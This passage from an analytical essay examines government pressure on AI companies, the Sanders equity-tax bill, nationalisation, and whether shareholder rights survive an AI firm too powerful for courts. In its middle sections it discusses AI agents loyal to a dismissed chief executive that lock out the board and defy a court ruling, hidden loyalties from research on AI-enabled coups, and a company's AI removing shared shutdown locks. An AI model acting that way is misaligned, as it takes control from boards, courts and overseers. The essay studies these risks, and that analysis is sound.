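The mildest pressure a government can apply to a company is to stop buying its products. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which also discourages defence contractors from using its models. Losing those other customers was a greater danger to Anthropic than losing its Pentagon contract, which was worth at most $200 million, a tiny part of its revenue.

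Anthropic sued over its designation as a supply chain risk, which its shareholders could not have done on their own behalf. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld" (November 2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The dispute concerned free speech and security law rather than takings, because a company has no property right in a customer's future orders.

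An order to withdraw a product is stronger, because it affects sales to everyone. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (Lawfare, "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing ...", October 2026). Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of sales of those models, but a claim for compensation would have been weak. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that even a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), an appeals court also rejected a claim by a gun importer whose permits the government had revoked, because a trader has no property right to continue trade that depends on the government's permission.

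Officials may also influence who runs a company. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on 23 November 2026, less than two weeks after he resigned over reports about his personal conduct. President Trump claimed credit, according to NPR's "Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia" (November 2026), and the board cited input from the government when it said his return posed no risk to national security. It is unclear how much the president's view mattered, but if it was decisive, he influenced one of a board's most important decisions without owning a share or issuing an order. A shareholder who sued the directors would have to overcome the business judgment rule and prove a loss. Nvidia's shareholders can at least vote the directors out, because no single shareholder controls the company.

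### The golden share in US Steel and the stake in Intel

A golden share gives its holder, usually a government, a veto over specified decisions, regardless of its financial stake. The US government acquired one in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel. The share lets the president stop US Steel from moving its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, sending production abroad, or closing certain plants early. Three months later, the company dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its mill in Granite City, Illinois, after the administration objected.

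US Steel's public shareholders lost nothing by this. They received $55 a share in cash, about 40% more than the market price before the deal. The burden of the veto fell on Nippon Steel and its shareholders. Nippon had accepted the terms, so it had no obvious claim to compensation, though it would probably have lost the deal if it had refused.

In August 2025 the government also became a large shareholder in the chipmaker Intel. It paid $8.9 billion for 433 million shares, or about a tenth of the company, at $20.47 each. The market price that day was $24.80, so the shares were worth about $10.7 billion. The discount understates what existing shareholders gave up, because nearly all the money came from federal awards that Intel had expected to receive without issuing shares. The administration has often done this, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026).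 But the awards had conditions, and Intel might not have received all the money. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

An Intel shareholder who thought the government paid too little for its shares could bring a derivative suit against the directors. Damages would be hard to prove, because within months the shares were trading well above their market price on the day of the deal. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimates that the administration holds stakes, warrants or golden shares in about 20 companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*).

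### What the Sanders bill would leave a 1% holder

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026 to give the public a much larger stake in AI companies. The bill would tax them in shares instead of cash. Each company with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue would have to issue new shares until the Treasury held 50% of every class, even if the company's charter said otherwise. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from AI, and the tax would then apply only to the AI part.

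The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* points out that a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100, not hand over 50. In general, if the government ends up with a fraction g of a company and pays nothing, a holder who began with a fraction s keeps

s × (1 − g)

A 1% holder would therefore keep 0.5%. If Anthropic's total value stayed at its initial $1.5 trillion, the stake would fall from $15 billion to $7.5 billion, and an $83 share would be worth $41.50.

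The holder's share of the votes would also halve. If a company has 100 shares and its founder owns 10 that carry ten votes each, a holder of one ordinary share has 1 of 190 votes, or 0.53%. The tax would double the number of shares in both classes, leaving that holder with 1 of 380 votes, or 0.26%. The founder's votes would fall from 52.6% of the total to 26.3%, and the Treasury would have 50%. Since some private shareholders never vote, 50% would normally be enough to win, so control over the minority would pass from the founder to the Treasury.

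The bill's effect is harder to predict at Anthropic, where control depends on two special shares. Read literally, the bill would give the Treasury a second Class F share and a second Class T share. The Treasury and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would then have equal votes in electing most of the board.

The bill would also weaken other shareholders' legal remedy for bad treatment. A seven-member commission, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the government's shares and choose directors. Those directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of the other shareholders. Nobody could sue these directors, or challenge a board decision, for advancing those aims.

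Under the tax, a company would also owe the Treasury one share for every share it later sold or gave to an employee. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion, half of it already owned by the Treasury, sold $80 billion of new shares at a fair price. The company would then be worth $1,080 billion, and the Treasury's half would rise from $500 billion to $540 billion. The new investors would own $80 billion, leaving the earlier private shareholders with $460 billion. In effect, half of the money raised would pass from them to the Treasury. This would be very expensive for a lab with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments. A company that underpaid the tax would owe a 60% stake, which would cut a shareholder's original 1% stake to 0.4%.

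The government and minority shareholders would have one common interest, in receiving dividends. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, proposes paying out 5% of the fund each year, or more than $1,000 per American. The bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell shares, so much of the cash would have to come from dividends, which private shareholders would receive too. But to pay a 5% dividend on all its shares, Anthropic would need $75 billion a year, more than twice its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

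### Whether a stock tax is a taking

In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors who proposed the tax, rely on a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. They are right that a government can accept goods instead of cash, and courts rarely treat a tax as a taking.

The oyster case is a weaker precedent than they suggest. Maryland took only 10% of the shells, and in *Horne* the Supreme Court distinguished the case because wild oysters had belonged to the state. Sanders's bill similarly calls AI a public resource built from humanity's collective work. But investors also paid for the chips and the engineers, and the bill's 50% stake is much closer to the 47% of the raisin crop at issue in *Horne* than to Maryland's 10%.

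The government could reply that it had taken nothing. Every shareholder would still have the same number of shares, and issuing new ones would cost the company no cash. The *Starr* ruling also treated dilution as harm to the company, so individual shareholders might not be able to sue. An AI company's board, unlike AIG's, would have good reason to bring the case itself. No court has decided whether a tax of this kind is constitutional.

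The question may not arise soon. Roll Call (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027, though Sanders could reintroduce it.

### Smaller, voluntary stakes

On 5 June 2026, President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. He described a "partnership" in which the public could get pieces of the companies, but gave no percentage. Talks centred on companies handing over shares voluntarily, perhaps to fund payments to households, according to Ma (2026) in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*.

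OpenAI's Sam Altman first suggested the idea to Trump in early 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that he told Sanders the public should own part of the AI companies but that he could not support 50%. OpenAI later floated a 5% stake and wanted other labs to give up shares too. Tom's Hardware notes that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would take part. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reports that the two had not discussed a stake as of early July. Steven Boykey Sidley writes in the Daily Maverick that some technology investors have discussed 5% to 10% as a condition of doing business in the United States.

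| Deal or proposal | Government's stake | What the company gets | What a 1% holder keeps | Government's votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 2025 | About 10% | $8.9 billion, mostly from existing federal awards | About 0.9% | Usually cast with the board |
| Trump's "partnership" | No figure | Not specified | Depends on the stake | Not specified |
| OpenAI's proposal | 5% | Not specified | 0.95% | Not specified |
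| Technology investors' version | 5–10% | Permission to operate | 0.90–0.95% | Not specified |
| Sanders bill | 50% | Nothing | 0.50% | Half of every class |

The 5% plan would cost a 1% holder of a $1.5 trillion company $750 million, a tenth of what the Sanders bill would cost. But the plan is "voluntary" in the sense that the company's board agrees to it, usually without asking minority shareholders.

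Shareholders could sue the directors for giving away $75 billion of stock. The directors' best defence would be that the company had received something valuable in return, such as better treatment from regulators. Bearer-Friend and Polcz object to the plan because they regard such an exchange as a bribe to hold off regulation. They also expect voluntary stakes to carry no voting rights, and warn that a later administration could cancel them.

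### The case for public ownership and the investors' objections

Sanders argues that AI companies trained their models on the work of millions of people, who deserve a share of the profits and a say in how the technology develops. Sidley adds that taxpayers funded much of the early research. These are good reasons for the companies to pay the public something, but they do not establish that the right amount is half, or that shareholders in a chipmaker owe as much as shareholders in a lab. The bill covers chipmakers and labs, along with data centres and robotics, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) lists the huge number of companies affected among the bill's practical problems.

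The order of June 2026 showed that an AI company can lose its best product overnight. Bearer-Friend and Polcz also argue that a tax set by statute would be more predictable than repeated bargaining with the White House. But the bill would not take away the government's power to issue such orders, so shareholders might give up half the company and still face them.

Investors object most strongly to being forced to give up shares when this seems to punish success. If they expected the government to take half of every successful lab without paying, they would pay less for shares in new ones. The American Action Forum warns that government directors at every AI company could lead competitors to coordinate, although the bill forbids the commission from using its votes that way.

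Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute doubts that a government can regulate a company neutrally while owning part of it (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, fears that state ownership would give officials a tool for surveillance and censorship.

In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued against Senator Bernie Sanders's plan from the left. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, published on Schneier on Security, they say that a government with a large stake would want the companies to make more money and would weaken regulation to help them. They blame Norway's dependence on its oil companies for slowing its climate policy, and would prefer energy taxes and publicly run AI models that compete with private ones.

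The danger that Schneier and Nathan Sanders describe could benefit minority shareholders. A government that depended on AI dividends would have the motive and the power to make a founder pay them. This benefit is more likely with a passive stake than under the senator's bill, which requires the government's directors to put other aims first.

### Nationalisation

Full nationalisation would end shareholders' ownership. An American president probably could not order it alone. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he needed authority from Congress. Congress could authorise nationalisation, but the government would then owe the owners just compensation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who favours open international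 investment in AI companies, has proposed further safeguards against expropriation.

Compensation can be generous when a government wants shareholders' consent, as the East India Company's annuity was, but shareholders can also receive nothing. When Britain nationalised the failing bank Northern Rock in 2008, it told an independent valuer to price the shares as if the bank had no government support, and he concluded that they were worth zero. Shareholders lost in the English courts and then, in 2012, at the European Court of Human Rights. As in the AIG case, judges would not make the public pay for value that public money had created.

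A government that paid the market price would underpay even a healthy company's minority shareholders if insiders knew of a breakthrough that the market had not priced in. A controller could underpay them in the same way in a freeze-out merger.

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, said in June 2026 that he had been warning other technology leaders for months that nationalisation was coming. In August, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposed turning the two labs into public agencies if investors abandoned them, with no generous payout for those investors. By then the shares would be cheap, and the *Starr* reasoning might reduce compensation further if the labs were surviving only on public money. Investors have not abandoned Anthropic so far. Buying the whole company at its November offering price would cost about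 $1.5 trillion, more than a quarter of federal revenue in fiscal year 2025.

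## Whether shareholders' rights survive a firm the courts cannot compel

Shareholders' legal protections all depend on someone carrying out an order. If a company refused to pay an appraisal award, for example, a court could make its bank hand over the money. Pessimists about AI shares think that an AI company might one day become too powerful for this. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

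1. A property right needs someone to enforce it.
2. An AI company could come to defy the enforcer, or capture it.
3. The people who direct the company's AI would by then no longer need shareholders' money or goodwill.
4. They would therefore honour shares only if they chose to.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true of the same company at the same time.

### A share without an enforcer

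Unlike a gold coin kept in a drawer, a share depends on other people, because it consists of duties they owe the holder. Directors have to count the holder's vote, and the company has to pay the dividends it declares. If they refuse, the holder needs someone stronger than the company to make them comply.

As Alexander Hamilton wrote in 1788, courts have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment". In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling, President Jackson did not enforce it, and by 1839 the army had driven most of the Cherokee from their land.

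People often keep promises that no court enforces. The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein found in 1992 that New York diamond dealers traded valuable stones on a handshake and kept their disputes out of court. A dealer who cheated would lose his reputation, and with it his living. A property right therefore needs either an enforcer or a lasting reason for the other side to cooperate, so pessimists about shareholders' rights also have to show that an AI company's controllers would stop needing shareholders.

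### A board dismisses its chief executive

Suppose the directors of an AI company dismiss the chief executive, whose legal authority ends at once. They try to cancel the executive's access to the company's systems, but the AI agents that run those systems obey only the executive. The agents lock out the successor, keep paying the suppliers and continue to guard the model weights.

The directors go to court. Delaware has a fast procedure for deciding who validly holds an office, and a judge rules for the board within weeks. If the chief executive ignores the ruling, the judge can impose fines, order an arrest for contempt and tell the company's banks to deal only with the board. The police can enter a data centre and cut the power.

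In December 2026, American courts could almost certainly compel AI companies to obey their orders. The suppliers that rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic could switch the chips off before the police arrived. Google owns its chips, but it has buildings, bank accounts and staff that American courts can reach.

The outcome could be different if hospitals and banks could not function without the company's models, because cutting the power would then hurt the public more than the chief executive. If the police also relied on those models, they might be unable to act at all, leaving the directors with a valid court order that nobody could carry out.

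When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, he returned because hundreds of employees took his side. The chief executive in this example does not need employees' support. Employees can change their minds, resign or testify, but AI agents with a fixed loyalty might do none of these.

Large shareholders would be no safer than small ones. A founder with 82% of the votes, or a trust that can replace most of the board, can only choose directors. If the AI does not follow those directors' instructions, whoever commands it has taken control from the controlling shareholder too.

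The company could also persuade officials who depend on its models to weaken shareholders' rights, and the courts would then apply the weaker law. This would be harder to notice than open defiance and would require much less power. The directors of the Dutch East India Company managed it in the seventeenth century because many of them also held public office.

### Whose instructions the AI follows

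The result of the dismissal depends on whom the AI systems obey when people give them conflicting instructions.

| Whom the AI obeys | What happens after the dismissal | Main danger to minority shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive personally | The chief executive stays in charge | Dividends and votes depend on one person's wishes |
| Whoever holds the passwords | Whoever acts first wins | An insider or thief could take over the company |
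| The board | The successor takes over | The board may serve a controlling shareholder |
| The government | Officials decide who runs the company | Officials could also take the company |
| The law, including court orders | The AI helps carry out the ruling | The AI may misread the law, or lawmakers may change it |

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how AI could help a small group seize control of a state. Coups have always needed the help of many people, such as soldiers and officials, and can fail if enough of them refuse. AI that did these people's work would remove that check. Leaders might openly make AI systems loyal to themselves, or someone might secretly build in a loyalty that inspectors would struggle to find. A few people might also keep the most capable systems for their own use.

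Davidson and his co-authors recommend training AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, checking it for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the same capabilities. These measures are meant to protect citizens but would also protect shareholders, because an AI that won't help a chief executive defy a government probably won't help a chief executive defy a board.

*Claude's constitution*, written by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues and published by Anthropic, describes the values and behaviour that the company intends its Claude models to have. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the California Law Review's website, highlights its instruction that Claude refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". A model that followed this instruction would not help a dismissed chief executive hold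 on to the company.

But an intention does not prove how a model will behave, and an essay in Lawfare points out that Anthropic's own research shows how little anyone can see of Claude's inner workings. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, adds that the document does not say who may change it or who must approve a change. He thinks it is much too early to make it hard to amend, since people are still finding its mistakes. While it remains easy to amend, shareholders would have to trust whoever can rewrite it.

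The blogger Scott Alexander doubts that a chief executive could secretly redirect a company's AI. He compares it to a hospital's chief executive trying to get the hospital to poison the patients he dislikes. He thinks someone like Altman would have to replace the staff who train the models to behave as intended with loyal and extremely competent people, who would then have to change every important model, probably over several months, without anyone telling the government. The company would also need a decisive lead over all its rivals.

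Critics reply that the whole company could turn its AI to its own advantage, so the chief executive would not have to deceive anyone inside it. This is a serious problem for outside shareholders, because employees who would never help one person overthrow a government might still agree to keep the profits for themselves and the founders.

### Whether controllers would still need shareholders

Suppose a company owes its minority shareholders $100 billion, and the people in charge could keep the money. If they did, investors would stop trusting them, and they would lose the benefit of outside money. If that benefit is worth $10 billion a year, then at a discount rate of 8%, losing it forever costs them $10 billion / 0.08 = $125 billion, so they are better off paying. If the company becomes profitable enough that outside money is worth only $5 billion a year, losing that benefit costs $62.5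 billion, and they are better off keeping the $100 billion. A court that could enforce the debt would protect shareholders in both cases.

Controllers have other reasons to pay shareholders. Engineers paid in stock might leave if it became worthless, though this matters less as AI does more of the engineering. Customers might also avoid a company that had cheated its investors, unless they had no alternative.

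The controllers also need to trust one another. Anthropic, for example, has seven founders, who would need another way to divide the company if shares no longer determined who got what. Each might worry about being the next to lose out. This gives insiders a good reason to respect one another's shares, but they could still agree to disregard outsiders' shares.

If the company were rich enough, the controllers could pay everyone else without giving up much that they cared about. They might do so out of decency, habit or a wish for a quiet life, but if those were their only reasons, they could stop at any time.

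### Pricing the risk

A shareholder can put a rough price on this danger. Let D be next year's payout, r the discount rate and g the yearly growth of the payout. Let h be the chance each year that the people in charge permanently stop honouring shareholders' claims. The value of the shares is then about

V = D / (r + h − g)

The risk h has the same effect as a higher discount rate, because each future payment now has to survive every year before it. At r = 8% and g = 5%, the values are:

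| Yearly risk h | Value | Loss compared with no risk | Chance that claims survive 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33D | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 29D | 14% | 86% |
| 1% | 25D | 25% | 74% |
| 2% | 20D | 40% | 55% |
| 5% | 12.5D | 63% | 21% |

For instance, an investor might see a 20% chance that a company will escape the courts' control within 20 years, and a 50% chance that its controllers would then abandon outside shareholders. The combined risk is 10% over 20 years, or about 0.5% a year. If the risk continued at that rate, it would reduce the value of the shares by about a seventh.

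The loss is greater for fast-growing companies because more of their value lies in the distant future. If payouts grew at 7% a year instead of 5%, a 2% yearly risk would reduce the value from 100D to 33D. Companies that pay no dividends for a long time are also more exposed. To give investors 10% a year, an $83 share that paid nothing for 20 years would have to be worth $558 at the end of that period. With a 2% yearly risk, it would have to be worth about $836 in the cases where the claims survived.

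The formula treats h as constant, but controllers would be most able to abandon shareholders when the company was most successful. Take the company in the freeze-out example, whose 10% chance of a $50 trillion breakthrough, against $0.5 trillion otherwise, gave it an expected value of $5.45 trillion. Suppose the controllers always honour shares in the ordinary case, but only half the time after the breakthrough. The expected value to shareholders falls to

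0.1 × 0.5 × 50 + 0.9 × 0.5 = $2.95 trillion

The overall chance that shareholders lose their claims is only 5%, yet the shares lose 46% of their value.

Nobody can tell from the share price alone how worried investors are. At an 8% discount rate, shares are worth about 33 times their annual payout if payouts grow at 5% a year with no risk that the controllers will stop them. They are worth the same if payouts grow at 7% with a 2% yearly risk. A high price may mean that investors trust the controllers, or that they distrust them but expect enough growth to compensate.

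The risk that an AI company abandons its shareholders is separate from the risk of catastrophe. If the company abandons them while the rest of the economy carries on, they lose money that other investors keep. In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused AI labs of gambling with people's lives, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* listed mock risk factors for an AI company's prospectus, including the collapse of civilisation. That risk gives investors little reason to prefer other assets, because bonds and houses would be useless too.

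### Whether shares could buy galaxies

Some people expect shares in AI companies to make their owners extremely rich, perhaps rich enough to own whole galaxies. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel make a conditional version of this claim in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. Today, extra machines lose value when there are too few workers to use them, just as a third hammer is little use to someone with two hands. If AI and robots could replace all labour, new machines would stay useful and nearly all income would go to their owners. Unless governments taxed capital heavily, almost everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when this happened and saved the most afterwards, or to their heirs.

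Trammell and Patel ask what would follow if people kept their property, without arguing that they would. Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that the conclusion follows, but lists assumptions that their essay leaves unstated. One is that humans continue to own most of the capital and make sensible decisions about it, even though AI is far more capable than they are. Another is that somebody respects private property indefinitely, however much of it one person claims. Mowshowitz finds this world implausible, and notes that Trammell and Patel themselves call for heavy taxes on wealth.

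Minority shareholders must also assume that the people who manage the capital will pay those who own it. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel observe that if large investments earn more than small ones, people would ideally give all their capital to a few investors in return for a promised share of the returns. A share in a company is already such a promise, and the pessimists question whether anyone would keep it.

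Other sceptics doubt that any human property would survive. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares asserting property rights against a superintelligent AI to waving a crayoned ownership claim at the sea. An AI that nobody controlled would have no obvious reason to care about entries in a share register. Several such AIs could respect one another's property without respecting anyone else's.

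One proposal is to let AIs own property, so that they have a stake in the legal system too. Mowshowitz replies that AIs would then end up with nearly all the capital, because they would invest it better than humans. But if AIs could not own anything, they would find it hard to trade, and he doubts the property system could keep working.

Alexander is more hopeful about cases in which people keep control. He expects successful AI companies to train their models to behave like good remote workers, who serve customers, obey the law and answer to some kind of board. Rich people and officials would want to preserve the existing order, and nobody would have much time to replace it. Money and shares could then survive the arrival of superintelligence largely through inertia.

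Yudkowsky's objection is strongest if nobody controls the AI, whereas Alexander assumes that someone does. Even then, shareholders are safe only if whoever controls the AI answers to them or to a court. Officials and executives could preserve money in general and still cancel one company's shares.

Beren Millidge (2024) argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that owners could also lose power without anyone breaking the law. Landowning aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of politics, but they lost their dominance within one or two centuries, peacefully in many countries. Most of the growth was in new kinds of business that they did not own. If existing owners lose even 1% of their share of the economy to newcomers in each round of growth, that share halves after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks the real loss is far higher,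 and that AIs with their own money could be the newcomers.

This comparison fits the owners of houses and farmland better than it fits AI shareholders, who already own part of the new industry. Millidge also admits that owners could become much richer while their share of the economy shrinks. The more relevant point for shareholders is that managers already know far more about a company than its investors, who can do little beyond preventing the worst abuses. If AI ran companies faster than people could follow, shareholders might lose practical control long before their legal ownership changed.

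### Why powerful people's promises are hard to believe

The controllers of an AI company might sincerely want to promise that they will always honour its shares, because investors would then pay more for them. "Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?" (Daron Acemoglu, 2003) explains why rulers have difficulty making binding promises. Ordinary people can make binding contracts because the state enforces them, but no higher authority enforces the state's own promises. A ruler can therefore agree to a deal that benefits everyone and then break it once the other side has done its part. A company that no court could compel would likewise be unable to bind itself to honour its shares.

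Douglass North and Barry Weingast's "Constitutions and Commitment" (1989) describes a possible solution. England's Stuart kings forced subjects to lend them money, and in 1672 Charles II stopped payments to the bankers who had lent to him. After the revolution of 1688, the king needed Parliament's consent to tax, and many of the government's lenders had allies there. Parliament had also just shown that it could replace a king. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in the 1730s.

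Later historians have questioned this account. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in 2006 that British borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades after 1688, and rose and fell mainly with wars. New institutions may therefore take a long time to earn investors' trust. If an AI company grew powerful within ten years, they might not have that long.

Even so, the English example shows that a promise is believable only if someone other than the ruler can punish a breach and wants to. For an AI company, that arrangement has to be in place before the company can escape the courts, because afterwards the controllers could abandon it as easily as they could abandon the shareholders.

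Acemoglu and James Robinson used similar reasoning to explain why European elites gave workers the vote in the nineteenth century. Workers could threaten a revolt, but the threat would not last, so they had no reason to believe a promise of later redistribution. The vote gave them lasting power to enforce that promise. Trammell and Patel respond to the worry that people will lose such power once the economy no longer needs their labour. They argue that power can also come from the ability to cause destruction, and that this ability might remain widespread. Mowshowitz agrees with the researcher Jan Kulveit that AI would eventually make threats of destruction useless as well. Either way, shareholders as a group gain little from the argument, since owning a share does not give anyone a means of threatening the company.

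AI might make promises easier to keep because, as Trammell and Patel note, it may be much easier to commit an AI to a policy than to commit a person to one. A company could train its models to refuse to help anyone cancel its shares or evade a court order, and let outsiders verify this. But this binds the company's controllers only if they can't retrain the models, and no leading AI company is known to have given up that ability.

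### Bostrom's open global investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) contains the most developed proposal for protecting investors. Bostrom proposes that companies open to investors worldwide develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) under rules set by a government. AGI here means AI capable enough to transform the economy, the labour market and national security. In the preamble to a later version, Bostrom calls this model "basically the status quo" and says he does not hold the idea with great conviction. He wants people to compare it with more radical plans, such as a secret government project or an international laboratory.

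His main example is a single American company, AGI Corp, though the model also allows several competing companies. It has these features:

- **Wide shareholding.** Individuals, pension funds and governments everywhere can buy shares, including those of America's rivals, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country. Charities that aim to benefit humanity would ideally hold a significant portion.
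- **Several classes of shares.** All of them share in profits, but in his illustration they carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. Only citizens of countries that accept rules for responsible AI might be able to buy those with more votes.
- **Stronger governance.** The board meets more often than at an ordinary large company and has more resources for internal oversight.
- **Legal protection.** The United States promises not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell. Ideally it puts these promises into laws and treaties.
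- **Dispersed assets.** The company puts many of its data centres, and perhaps copies of its model weights, in other countries, so that no single government can seize everything.
- **Shared shutdown keys.** Several countries hold cryptographic keys with which they can jointly stop the company's American data centres.

Each country uses its shutdown key to send regular signed messages to the data centres, which run only while enough messages arrive. Suppose nine countries hold keys and the data centres need four messages. If five countries stop sending, the other four keep the system running, so no country can halt the company alone. If six stop, or two-thirds of the total, the system shuts down until those countries are satisfied.

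Bostrom gives three reasons for this design. Property law is old and familiar, so he thinks people may trust it more than an institution invented for AI. Wide ownership gives influential people everywhere a personal reason to defend the company's property rights, and gives rival countries a peaceful way to share in its success. The plan is also realistic, because AI companies and their investors would lose much less under it than under nationalisation.

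He expects AI companies to need this political support more than defence contractors do. Contractors protect themselves partly by spreading factories and jobs across many districts, but an AI company may employ few people and be blamed for unemployment elsewhere. Its enormous profits would also make it a tempting target.

Bostrom also claims that his model would be less unequal than an American government project. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates that the coefficient for worldwide share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92. If all Americans, who are about 4.2% of the world's population, owned equal parts of a national project and nobody else owned any, the coefficient would be about 1 − 0.042, or 0.96.

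The comparison is fair for money, but the gap is small, and the coefficient doesn't show that poor Americans would do better under the national project while foreigners with savings would do better under Bostrom's. The figures are also a poor measure of control. If 1% of AGI Corp's shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, the owners of that 1% would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom hopes that votes will be widely spread too, but he also suggests giving the 1,000-vote shares to founders and other key parties.

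In 2026 the United States moved closer to his model when SpaceX and Anthropic listed their shares, but the June export order against Anthropic and the Sanders bill were moves in the opposite direction.

### Objections to the model

*Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* sorts the criticisms into three groups: the model won't work, it won't do enough, and it will have bad side effects. Critics in the first group point out that China limits foreign investment and closely controls its companies, and that even the United States may be unable to make a credible promise to investors. Bostrom answers that investors still buy American bonds, so they must trust the country's financial commitments. Bonds are a weak comparison, though, because the US government borrows every year and a default would raise its interest rates, whereas it would need to seize an AI company only once.

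Other critics say the model does nothing about AI that escapes human control and does not lead towards a pause in development. Bostrom replies that governments could add safety rules to it, though he concedes that a pause would need a different plan. He also argues that the company and the government could each stop a dangerous project, whereas a government project would have only one such check.

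Wei Dai, a computer scientist, objects that the model would reward founders and early investors for increasing the danger to humanity. Bostrom thinks it might be wrong to punish people financially for following incentives that society had set, and prefers to rely on praise and blame. He would accept higher taxes on their gains, but not rates close to 100%. Dai's objection is a strong argument against giving founders extra votes, but a weaker one against rewarding index-fund investors, who bought small stakes in AI companies without choosing to.

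The most serious problem for minority shareholders is that Bostrom designed these protections mainly to guard against governments, and they work less well against the company's own controllers.

| Measure | Against a government that wants the company | Against controllers who stop honouring shares |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shareholding | Influential owners have a reason to object | Helps while the controllers still need those owners |
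| Laws and treaties | Breaking them is costly | Little help, because they bind states |
| Dispersed assets | No government can seize everything | Mixed: foreign courts can reach some assets, but the home court can reach fewer |
| Shutdown keys | Enough countries can stop the data centres | Works if the company cannot remove the locks |

Dispersing the assets could make what the pessimists fear more likely. If the United States could not seize AGI Corp's data centres, it would also find it harder to make the company pay a dividend. Bostrom limits this problem by leaving the government free to regulate the company and block its products. But shareholders would still give up some protection against the company in return for protection against the state.

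The shutdown keys are the most promising part of the model for shareholders, because several outside parties could use them against either danger. The countries that hold the keys would have to agree in advance that cheating shareholders was a reason to use them, and accept losing the company's services during a shutdown. Someone independent would also have to inspect the locks, since the company's own AI might be the best tool for removing them.

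Bostrom intends his model for the period before superintelligence, and hopes that people will have better advice about what should replace it by the time superintelligence arrives. The model could still help shareholders after that if it had prevented any company from becoming too powerful for the courts to compel.

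## Which legal categories could bound such firms

American law imposes special duties on some private businesses, such as utilities and banks, and occasionally treats a company as part of the government. These categories might restrain an AI company when its shareholders cannot. Whether a state can fairly add such duties after investors have bought their shares depends partly on what a corporation is.

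### A contract or a grant of power

Dartmouth College began in 1769 with a royal charter and twelve trustees who chose their own successors. In 1816 New Hampshire's legislature enlarged the board to 21 and had the governor fill the new seats. The old trustees sued William Woodward, the college's former treasurer, for its records and seal. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the Supreme Court ruled for the trustees because the charter was a contract, and the Constitution forbids states from impairing contracts.

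The ruling also contains the best-known statement of the opposite view. Chief Justice John Marshall called a corporation "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law", with only the powers its charter gives it. Justice Joseph Story added that a state granting a charter could reserve the right to change it later, and states soon began to do this routinely. Delaware's corporation law makes its own future amendments part of every company's charter, so people who buy shares in Anthropic accept that Delaware may change the terms.

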